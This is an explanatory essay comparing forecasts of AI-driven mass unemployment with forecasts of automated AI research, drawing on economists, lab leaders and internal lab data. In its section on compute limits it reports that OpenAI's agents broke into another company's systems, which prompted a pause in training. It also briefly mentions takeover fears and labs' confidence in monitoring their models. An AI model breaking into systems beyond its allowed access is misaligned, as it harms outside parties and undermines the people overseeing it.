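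Christiano thinks the best argument against his view is the comparison of humans with chimpanzees. Their brains are not very different, but only humans build cities. If AI made a similar leap, the last version before the leap might be nearly useless, and there would be little warning. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas AI companies try to make every model as useful as they can, so AI's usefulness should rise more steadily.

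Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, went through this argument point by point in 2021 and then debated it with Christiano. Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay near its usual rate until the world suddenly ended. One reason was that smooth progress in a technology can have abrupt effects. In a nuclear reactor, the chain reaction dies out if each split atom causes an average of 0.999 others to split, but keeps growing if the average is 1.001.

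Yudkowsky's other reason, which has more to do with jobs, is that rules and institutions limit how fast the economy can change, whatever the technology can do. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the remaining time goes on approval. An AI that could build houses cheaply would face the same laws that stop people from building them now. So an AI good enough to double the economy might never do so, because a lab would build a far more powerful prototype before most employers started using the older system.

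Christiano replied that AI research would speed up in steps. At some point, people and AI together would improve AI twice as fast as people could alone. The next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three months. Along the way, people would see poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and coding would become much faster before anything drastic happened.

The prediction about coding has held up well, judging by the growth in Claude's time horizon and in the share of Anthropic's code it writes. That growth was fast, but gradual enough for people to watch. It doesn't show that ordinary jobs go first, because it happened inside AI companies while national unemployment barely changed. If AI improves gradually at both research and office work, either could be fully automated first.

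Christiano also allowed that a fast takeoff would be very likely in one case, where people refused to use AI for AI research, or were unable to, and then one day became willing. A government might cause this by banning automated AI research and later lifting the ban.

Even a takeoff that passes Christiano's test might give little warning. A calculation in *a slow takeoff might still look fast* assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for people and that its output triples every year. If human output stays constant, the numbers work out as follows:

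| Year | AI output as a share of human output | Growth in total output over the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | – |
| 2 | 4% | 2% |
| 3 | 11% | 7% |
| 4 | 33% | 20% |
| 5 | 100% | 50% |
| 6 | 300% | 100% |

Total output almost doubles between the first year and the fifth, and a little ordinary growth in human output is enough to complete the doubling. Output then doubles again in a single year. So this counts as a slow takeoff, although AI goes from doing a ninth as much work as humanity to doing just as much in only two years. The calculation assumes everyone keeps working, so it can't show when unemployment would rise. But if AI's output did replace people's, the layoffs would probably be small in year 2 and enormous by year 5, leaving legislatures little time to respond.

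### Both within a few years

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects something close to this compressed version. In a May 2025 interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years.

Unemployment of 10 to 20 percent would count as mass displacement. The American rate was under 5 percent in 2025, so a rate of 10 percent would mean at least 8.5 million more people out of work, and 20 percent would mean at least 25 million. American unemployment has stayed above 10 percent for an extended period only during the Great Depression. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* contrasts the warning with a Goldman Sachs forecast that unemployment would rise by about half a percentage point while workers adjusted.

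According to Axios, Amodei and others feared that employers, many of them at almost the same time, would stop creating jobs, then stop replacing people who left, and then replace the remaining staff with AI agents. Amodei thought companies could go from using AI to help workers to using it to replace them within a couple of years. Retraining might not help much at that speed. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Transformer that AI could end up "chasing everyone who's chasing jobs", because it would learn new skills faster than displaced workers could.

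Amodei expects AI to build AI on a similar schedule. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that "powerful AI" could be as little as one to two years away, though it could also take considerably longer. He used the term for AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks on anything a person could do from a computer, and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He also wrote that one generation of AI might be able to build the next on its own in one to two years. The essay repeated the forecast about entry-level jobs, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported.

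Taken literally, the 2025 warning puts very high unemployment between May 2026 and May 2030, and the 2026 essay has AI building its successors as early as 2027. More than half of the period given for unemployment comes after 2027, so these dates lean slightly towards AI research being automated first, even though Amodei is best known for the warning about jobs. But both are loose statements about what could happen, so a difference of a year or so means little.

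A scenario from February 2026, described in Desmarais's *AI doomsday?*, has similar timing. It is a fictional memo dated June 2028, written by James Van Geelen, who runs the investment research firm Citrini, and the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah. In it, companies save money by laying off office workers and spend it on more AI, which justifies further layoffs. People who have lost income spend less, the United States falls into recession by mid-2027, and unemployment exceeds 10 percent by 2028. Protesters blockade the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI for weeks. By 2027, AI writes all computer code and handles research projects lasting weeks, so the layoffs don't come long before AI automates research. Van Geelen and Shah present the scenario as a thought experiment and say that events may not unfold this way.

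Amodei's warning had not come true by the summer of 2026. In July, Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (2026) reported that Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, saw no significant effect of AI on the American labor market. This makes the early part of Amodei's range look wrong, but it doesn't refute his forecast, which runs to 2030.

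Amodei's June 2026 essay is more cautious about jobs. He gives no unemployment figure and calls significant, lasting job loss "a decent possibility", because AI may replace human thinking in general, and faster than any earlier technology changed the economy. He is as confident as before about AI itself, and thinks powerful AI is likely if current trends last just a year or two longer. To gain time, he proposes wage insurance and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. He also wants independent testers to check whether new models can automate research in ways that increase other dangers, and would let the government block models that fail.

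Anthropic still plans for the worse outcomes. Its proposals on jobs, summarized in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, include a scenario with 10 percent unemployment and a more severe one. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) reports that Anthropic outlined three levels of disruption to the American job market in September, and that AI could eliminate one in five white-collar jobs within four years.

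That same month Amodei began to argue for slowing AI down. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes him as saying that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to work on alignment. In early December he added jobs as a reason, saying that the risk to employment might limit how fast companies deploy AI in the United States, but he opposed a pause by the American industry alone, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026). He would consider a worldwide pause that countries could verify, but thinks an agreement on one is extremely unlikely, according to a Chinese report of the same remarks, 格隆汇's *Anthropic CEO：出于就业风险考虑，AI的部署可能需要放缓* (2026).

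If governments slowed AI deployment but not development, they would delay mass job losses without delaying the automation of AI research, because a lab can use a model for its own research without selling it to anyone. AI research would then be more likely to be automated first, and voters would lose some of the early warning that Erdil and Barnett expect them to have.

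## The view that job losses will be slow because adoption is slow

Governments might not need to slow the deployment of AI, because employers may be slow to use it anyway. In AI as Normal Technology, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to transform work as much as the industrial revolution did, but over decades. Several economists who study growth and wages also expect slow change, for somewhat different reasons.

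This view is compatible with AI companies automating their own research quite soon. In a 2026 keynote published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan said that recursive self-improvement was achievable in the lab but "won't immediately put people out of work." If that is right, AI research could be automated before mass job losses happen, because AI companies use their own tools as soon as they have them, while most other employers take many years to adopt them.

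In February 2026, Hyperdimensional predicted that each leading lab's effective workforce, counting AI, would grow within a year or two from a few thousand to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands. It also described a scenario in which commentators would still dismiss automated research as another empty promise because little had changed for them.

Narayanan also warns that "an AI built its own successor" could mean very different things. It could mean that an AI tried many small changes to a model's design and kept whatever worked, which older software could already do. In that case, people would still do much of the research, so it would fall well short of full automation. Or it could mean that an AI replaced the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas go into AI.

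### Reorganizing work

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from invention to economic effect into four stages. Researchers make models more capable, companies turn them into products such as coding agents, and people learn to use the products. Finally, organizations, industries and laws adapt to the technology. Narayanan expects this last stage to take decades, and thinks it has not really begun even in software engineering, where people adopted AI early.

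Narayanan's main example is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove all the machines through belts and gears. When electricity arrived, owners tried putting an electric power source where the steam engine had been, and it didn't work well. The gains came after they realized they could send power wherever they needed it and arrange the factory around an assembly line. This took 40 years and also meant changing how they trained, hired and fired workers. Narayanan thinks AI agents will disappoint in the same way if companies treat them as drop-in replacements for staff.

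The four stages also explain why Narayanan and Kapoor are unimpressed by how many people have access to AI. In a 2025 guide to their views on AI as Normal Technology, they point out that a company can give hundreds of millions of people a new model overnight without changing what those people do. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on any given day. Narayanan makes a similar point about work in his slides for a World Bank conference, which report that 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. Both figures are too old to be a good guide to how much people use AI in late 2026.

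However, a technology can destroy particular occupations quickly even if it takes a long time to benefit society. The MIT researchers David Autor and Neil Thompson note in *Beyond Job Displacement* that factories wiped out the jobs of handloom weavers and frame knitters quite rapidly after 1815, while working-class living standards took five decades to start rising. Mass displacement would require more than a few such occupations to disappear.

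### Reliability, liability and law

Employers have practical reasons to hesitate to adopt AI agents. Suppose an agent is 70 percent accurate. It might succeed every time on 70 percent of tasks, in which case a company can give it those tasks and keep people for the rest. Or it might fail unpredictably 30 percent of the time on any task, so someone has to check all its work. Narayanan says none of the agent benchmarks his team looked at distinguish these cases.

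His team therefore measured reliability separately. They tested whether agents give consistent results, handle small changes in their surroundings, detect when they have failed, and avoid serious damage when they fail. Among models that three leading companies released over about two years, accuracy rose sharply but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan hopes reliability will improve, but for now he expects AI to work better alongside people than in place of them.

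Even a reliable agent will sometimes make a mistake, and someone has to be responsible for it. A doctor who relies on a bad diagnosis can face a malpractice suit, and a software company may be liable if its agent deletes a customer's data. In some fields the law forbids AI from doing the work, often for good reasons, and changing the law takes time even when those reasons no longer hold. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. AI also lacks much of the knowledge that professionals pick up on the job and never write down.

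Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that faster progress in the lab doesn't remove the obstacles to automating the economy with a good model, such as court cases, compliance work and old computer systems.

Many of these barriers don't protect bookkeepers or customer support agents. Software engineers don't have much legal protection either, so Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) chose them as a test case in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*. AI is unusually good at their work, and they have adopted it very quickly. Yet their employment is still growing, though probably more slowly than it would have without AI.

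Narayanan and Kapoor explain this by dividing an engineer's work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something the engineer understands well enough to be accountable for. AI has mostly sped up the building. They cite research on 100,000 developers in which AI agents led to an eightfold increase in lines of code but only 30 percent more software releases. This is about what one would expect if coding and debugging were a third of the job, as Narayanan estimates, because making a third of the work instantaneous can raise output by at most half.

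They think better AI won't change this much. Once AI can make a decision, all of a company's competitors can use AI to make it too, so the company needs people for harder decisions that still give it an advantage. They also want society to keep people accountable for what AI does, through law and shared norms, even if AI no longer needs human supervision.

Full automation of AI research would weaken this argument. The AI would have to decide what to try and find out whether it worked, so it would decide and do much of the delivering as well as build. In other fields, people would then keep these parts of the job mainly because the law requires it, because AI lacks local knowledge, or because people prefer dealing with humans. Those reasons could hold for a long time, but they are less secure than AI being unable to do the work. In a footnote to their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge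 that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI companies achieve recursive self-improvement.

### Weak links

Economists reach a similar conclusion by looking at the work that remains after automation. They use the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, caused by the failure of a few rubber seals called O-rings, to illustrate how one weak link can hold back a whole process. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarizes how the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this idea to AI. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing at roughly 2 percent a year, as it has since 1870.

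Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn the idea into a model in which the economy needs many different tasks and can't easily replace one with more of another. In an earlier draft, Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some of the tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, total output is multiplied by

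(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

With σ at 0.5, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, this equals 1/(1 − s). Software is about 2 percent of the economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2 percent. Their second example assumes that thinking work accounts for half of all pay, or a third of the economy.

| What machines do infinitely well | Gain if σ = 0.25 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
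|---|---|---|---|
| Everything software does now (2% of the economy) | 0.7% | 2% | 6% |
| All thinking work (a third of the economy) | 14% | 50% | 238% |

Conversable Economist reports a more pessimistic calculation by Jones. He assumes that cognitive labor makes up half of the economy's inputs and that AI replaces all of it, and finds that output rises by only 19 percent. The formula gives that figure when σ is 0.2. The results depend a lot on σ, which nobody has measured for an economy in which AI does all the thinking work.

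These numbers measure output, and they don't imply that few people would lose their jobs. In the second row of the table, machines take over work that earns half of all wages. Tens of millions of Americans would need other work, in an economy that had grown by only 50 percent. The calculation leaves out what these people do next, and output would rise further if they moved into the tasks that still needed people. If this happened within a few years, weak links would make the job losses harder on workers in one way, because there would be less new wealth to pay for retraining or benefits.

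The economists' case for slow job losses depends on automation being slow. Jones and Tonetti also simulate AI speeding up the discovery of new ideas, which then speeds up automation. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links. Their estimate of the pace of past automation, which they call a "heroic measurement," comes from asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when.

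Critics mostly dispute how fast automation will go. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor notes that growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in the fastest scenario Jones considers, but expects automation to come sooner and growth to reach at least 30 percent by then. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously economists take bottlenecks. Coey quotes a forecast from Jones and Tonetti's January draft that output would be only 4 percent higher by 2040. Jones and Tonetti revised their numbers two months later and warn that the new ones may also change.

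Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2024, is more skeptical still. Jones and Tonetti cite his 2024 estimate that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, and a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel that puts the figure at 0.7. Neither estimate rules out large job losses. In earlier work, Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo described "so-so" automation, which replaces workers without making production much more efficient. One example is a phone menu that is slightly cheaper than a receptionist. AI of this kind could eliminate many jobs while barely affecting growth.

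The same arithmetic applies to a single job. Suppose a tenth of an insurance claims handler's work has to stay human, perhaps because the law requires a person to hear appeals. If AI makes the other nine-tenths ten times faster, a claim takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of the time it used to, so each handler can deal with a little over five times as many claims. If AI does those nine-tenths instantly, each handler can deal with ten times as many, which is the limit however good the AI becomes.

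That limit guarantees work for only one handler in ten if the number of claims stays the same. For all of them to keep their jobs, the insurer would need ten times as many claims, which is hard to imagine.

### Rising demand and new kinds of work

For many other products, people do buy more when the price falls. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, e. If e is 1, halving the price doubles the quantity people buy.

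Suppose AI makes workers five times as productive and the price of what they make falls to a fifth. Customers then buy 5^e times as much, where e is the price elasticity of demand. Because each worker produces five times as much, the number of workers needed changes by a factor of 5^e / 5, or 5^(e − 1).

| Price elasticity of demand (e) | How much more customers buy | Employment compared with before |
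|---|---|---|
| 0 | No more | 20% |
| 0.5 | 2.2 times as much | 45% |
| 1 | 5 times as much | 100% |
| 1.5 | 11 times as much | 224% |

Farming is near the top of this table. People can eat only so much, so when machines made farmers more productive, most farm jobs disappeared. Narayanan and Kapoor think software is near the bottom. The number of programmers in the United States grew from almost none around 1950 to millions today, even as their tools became much better, because people kept finding uses for more code. Narayanan gives other examples in the keynote. Cash machines made it cheaper to open bank branches, so banks opened more of them and the number of tellers grew. The number of radiologists has also grown, despite a famous prediction ten years ago that AI would make them practically extinct within five years.

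Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses* observes that customers eventually have about as much of something as they want, and that after that, automation tends to mean fewer workers producing the same output. Nobody knows how close software is to that point.

The calculation also assumes that companies pass on all the savings. They may not, because they have little competition or because wages are only part of their costs. If workers become five times as productive but the price only halves, then even with an elasticity of 1, customers buy just twice as much, and employment falls to 40 percent. A company might also install AI within a year while its customers take five years to find new uses for the cheaper product. Employment could then drop sharply before it recovered, and a drop that long in enough industries would count as mass displacement.

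Autor and Thompson add that what happens to an occupation depends on which of its tasks machines take over. Forty years ago, computers seemed likely to eliminate the jobs of both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Software then took over the accounting clerks' simpler tasks, such as filing and basic arithmetic, and left them with the difficult ones. Fewer people could do the job, so employment fell by 32 percent and wages rose by 39 percent. For inventory clerks, scanners and software took over the tracking and pricing that had required training. More people could do what was left, and employment rose by 175 percent while wages fell by 13 percent.

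Autor and Thompson found this pattern more widely, across 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. It can be hard on workers. Some of the accounting clerks had to leave the occupation, and the new inventory clerks earned less than earlier ones.

New occupations also absorb workers. American statistical agencies had no category for web designers before 1990 or for data scientists before 2018. Autor and Thompson reject the idea that people could run out of new things to be expert in, but they warn that new work may not arrive fast enough, or be open to the people who lost the old work. Displaced factory workers, for example, rarely became programmers. Autor and Thompson also take seriously a future in which machines make human expertise worthless, and don't say whether that is the more likely outcome. Their argument therefore supports the slow view less than Narayanan and Kapoor's does,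 and they don't address whether AI companies would automate research in the meantime.

### How many employers use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI. According to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17 and 20 percent of businesses had done so in surveys from December 2025 to early May 2026. The rate was 37 percent among firms with at least 250 employees. By early May it was about 40 percent in the information sector and 34 percent in finance and insurance, but only about 14 percent in retail.

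TechInformed (2026), citing a paper by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, reports that just over 21 percent of businesses overall were using AI in the second quarter. Six months earlier, slightly over 20 percent had said they expected to be using it by then, so their plans predicted the overall rate quite accurately.

It is hard to say how fast adoption is growing. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), only about 9 percent of firms planned at the beginning of 2025 to use AI within six months, and about that many were using it by the end of June. Some of the later increase comes from a change in the survey. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about AI in any business function, which includes a lot of office work. Allen (2026) calculates in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that use grew by 68 percent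 under the old wording in the year to September 2025. At that rate, half of American firms would be using AI by early 2028. Under the new wording, use has grown by about three percentage points in half a year, and at that pace it would take until about 2031 to reach half.

Even if AI reached half of firms, that wouldn't tell us much about jobs, because a business counts as an AI user whether one person drafts emails with a chatbot or AI runs its whole call center. Adoption is also higher among individuals than among firms, or at least higher than firms report. Allen estimates that about 41 percent of people used generative AI for work in November 2025.

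Counting firms equally also understates how many people work at firms that use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, and that those firms employed 32 percent of workers. American private employers have roughly 135 million workers, so companies that already use AI probably employ more than 40 million people. If those companies alone cut about one job in eight, about five million people would be displaced, which would count as mass displacement. This could happen before the other four-fifths of firms start using AI, if the early adopters went from using it a little to using it for most of their office work.

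There may not be enough chips for all firms to adopt AI at once. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes cheaper than the worker. A shortage of chips keeps the price of AI high, which protects low-paid workers for longer than highly paid ones such as AI researchers. This protection may be brief, because by the figures in *AI 2027*, a single company would have enough chips for mass displacement, and automated researchers would probably look for ways to make AI cheaper to run.

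### What could speed things up

One reply to the electrification example is that an AI agent doesn't need a new building. Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker would read the same emails as the person it replaced, use the same software and report to the same manager. Unlike an electric motor, it could also help rewrite the office's procedures. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies can now deploy new capabilities instantly, but think this has made adoption only slightly faster.

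Evidence from software engineering partly supports both sides. Engineers took up coding agents quickly without waiting for their companies to reorganize, which suggests that electrification, which took 40 years, is a poor guide to how fast people start using AI. But releases rose much less than code did, so starting to use the agents was evidently not enough. An agent that could handle the rest of the job would test the drop-in idea much better, but it would need the reliability that Narayanan's team found lacking.

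New owners could also speed up adoption at firms whose managers are slow to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor mention investors who buy ordinary businesses, such as dental practices and accounting firms, to rebuild them around AI. They suspect this may turn out to be hype. If it works, though, competing firms would have to keep up or lose customers, and the speed of adoption would depend less on how quickly the average firm can change.

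Competition might even push firms to automate more than is good for them. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows how this could happen, using a model of an industry whose customers include its own workers. In the model, a firm that replaces a worker keeps all of the savings, but its competitors bear most of the sales lost when that worker spends less.

In their example, an industry has ten firms. A worker does a task for $100 and AI does it for $30, so replacing the worker saves $70. The displaced worker makes up $30 of the lost pay from a new job or benefits and loses the other $70. Half of that would have been spent on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales, and each firm bears a tenth of this, or $3.50. The firm that automates the task therefore gains $66.50, while the industry as a whole gains only $35.

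Each further task is harder to hand over to AI, and a firm stops automating when handing over the next task would cost as much as it gains. On these numbers, the firms automate nearly twice as much as would maximize their combined profits, and exactly twice as much if there are a very large number of firms. In that case, if integration costs stop them short of full automation, they end up with the same profits as if none of them had automated anything, and their workers are poorer. All the firms can foresee this, but a firm that held back alone would lose its savings and still be hurt by the others' automation.

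Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that better AI makes the problem worse, and that a universal basic income wouldn't fix it because it doesn't change what a firm gains by replacing one more worker. Retraining helps but isn't enough. Only a tax on automation equal to the sales other firms lose ($31.50 per task in the example) brings automation back to the level that is best for the firms together.

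The model gives reason to doubt that companies would limit automation to protect their customers' incomes, but it is less of a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. Its firms all choose how much to automate at the same moment, and only once, so it can't show how quickly job losses would come. High integration costs also reduce the excess automation, and Narayanan and Kapoor's central argument is that those costs are high.

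Companies may cut jobs without waiting to see how AI adoption goes. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and that most companies would come to the same conclusion within a year. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the cuts as a sign that a race among companies to automate has begun. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the cuts to financial pressure, since Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic, and they quote an employee who saw "very limited gains in productivity" from AI.

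Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey of over 1,000 executives for *Harvard Business Review*, in which 21 percent had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2 percent had done so because of AI they had put to use. They see this as evidence of hype, and they are probably right. But it also somewhat weakens their conclusion, because a company that cuts staff based on what it expects AI to do hasn't waited for any of the slow stages. If the AI then disappoints, the company may have to hire again, so these losses are less likely to last.

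A recession could have a similar effect. In good times, companies have reasons to avoid layoffs. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that layoffs cost severance pay, hurt morale and lose the experience that makes AI useful. When sales collapse, a company has to cut costs right away, and the people whose work AI can mostly do are an obvious choice for layoffs. The company may not need to replace them when sales recover.

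Suppose AI makes 1 percent of American jobs unnecessary each year, and employers keep most of the people in those jobs while business is good. After four years, nearly seven million jobs would be unnecessary. If most of these workers then lost their jobs within a few months during a recession, the unemployment rate could rise by about three or four percentage points more than it usually would in a recession, even though adoption had been slow. Employers who had let their staff shrink gradually would have fewer people left to cut. But a recession can start for reasons unrelated to AI, so it could cause mass job losses earlier, while people were still doing AI research.

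## How much of AI research has been automated

Whether mass job losses come before AI automates AI research depends partly on how much of that research AI already does. OpenAI and Anthropic both published internal data on this in 2026. In November, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an outside review of Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). By then AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies, though people still chose what to work on. Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

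### OpenAI's research intern

In the fall of 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern, able to do well-defined tasks under human direction, by September 2026. On September 6, it announced that it had one. The evidence is what the company calls preliminary statistics on how its researchers use coding agents.

Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they put in 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described this as more than three days of research output for each day that people work, but OpenAI counted hours of work, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end counts as much as one that spends them finding a serious bug. A minority of heavy users may also account for much of the total, since the median researcher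 used a little over $600 worth of AI a day and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

OpenAI sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. In January the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they were doing more of every type of task, especially technical help and monitoring training runs. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

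High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. That fraction could greatly understate their influence on planning, because a decision to cancel a project takes one sentence, while the code for the project may take thousands of lines. But people still set OpenAI's priorities, which suggests that the agents' part in planning is small.

The agents also often need human help with longer tasks. OpenAI grouped tasks by how long they would take a person, and had an AI system judge whether the agents succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

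OpenAI published newer figures in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex work on inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

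These rates depend on which tasks researchers give to agents. They overstate agents' abilities if people keep the hardest tasks for themselves, and understate their progress if people assign harder work as the agents improve. Either way, an AI that needs help with half of all half-day tasks is far from able to run a research program. To meet OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, agents would have to need far fewer interventions and do much of the planning too.

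### Claude's work at Anthropic

According to Anthropic's own account, published in June 2026, the total amount of code grew as Claude's share of the company's new code rose past 80 percent. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Claude has also become better at vague assignments. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, it succeeded without correction 76 percent of the time in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. However, another copy of Claude judges whether each task succeeded, and the mix of tasks changes over time. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little else. Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that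 would normally have taken two or three days.

When the goal is fixed and easy to measure, Claude already outdoes people. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The gains depend on how inefficient the original code was, so they don't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster.

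METR's time horizon, the length of software task that leading models can complete, has been doubling about every four months, down from seven. The trend looks the same when the AI has to succeed 80 percent of the time. METR found that Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's existing tasks could measure. Software tasks with a clear result are among the easiest parts of research to test, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do any two days of a researcher's work.

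Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models with weaker ones, in which AI agents far outdid two human researchers, comes closest to actual research. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed all the experiments and shared their findings with one another. They worked for 800 hours in total, while the two people had about a week, or roughly 80 working hours between them. The agents' computing cost $18,000, or about $22 an hour. That price would appeal to a lab, but the comparison shows how much a lot of cheap effort can achieve when there is a clear score, more than it shows that the agents were better researchers.

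### Why output figures overstate progress

The estimates of how much AI has sped up Anthropic vary widely, partly because they measure different things:

| Measure at Anthropic | Size | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer, spring 2026 | 8 times as much | 2024 |
| Researchers' estimates of their own output, March 2026 | 4 times as much | Working without AI |
| Informal staff estimates, fall 2026 | About 12 times | Working without AI |
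| Improvement of models on well-specified tasks, year to October 2026 | About 2 times as fast | March 2024 to October 2025 |

Anthropic says the figure for code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. This fits evidence from Narayanan and Kapoor that software releases rise much less than the amount of code does.

Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated the job would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic had presumably not thought them worth four years of an engineer's time, so it would be wrong to count them as four years of progress.

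The fourfold estimate is the median answer from a poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. The question covered only projects they would have been working on anyway, which excludes extra work but doesn't correct for people's poor sense of their own speed. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

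In a 2025 trial, METR randomly assigned the tasks of 16 experienced open-source developers to be done with or without AI. The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. When METR repeated the trial with newer tools, developers from the original group took about 18 percent less time with AI, though the margin of error included no effect. By then many developers were unwilling to do certain tasks without AI, so the new trial probably missed some of the largest gains. Neither trial provides much evidence about the agents of late 2026, but the first is a good reason not to accept claims of fourfold or twelvefold gains without other evidence.

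Staff surveys can also understate how much research has been automated. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used one to argue that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR criticized the survey's sample size, question framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, such as its own tests of the model, and would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

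Limited computing power also keeps progress from rising as much as output. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August 2026, but the company also had much more computing power than in 2025, so the increase can't all be due to agents. That month, new security restrictions cut the computing power for reinforcement learning on OpenAI's most advanced models by 59 percent in a week. Researchers offset about 85 percent of the drop by moving work to other models. This suggests that chips are still scarce, since researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting for them.

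Safety concerns could slow research in a similar way. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks after its agents broke into another company's systems in July. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects progress to depend increasingly on how confident labs are that they can monitor their models.

### How much faster the models improve

METR tried to measure progress itself, not just the work that goes into it. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data on unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

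The public part of the evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes other developers' models, the figure falls to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

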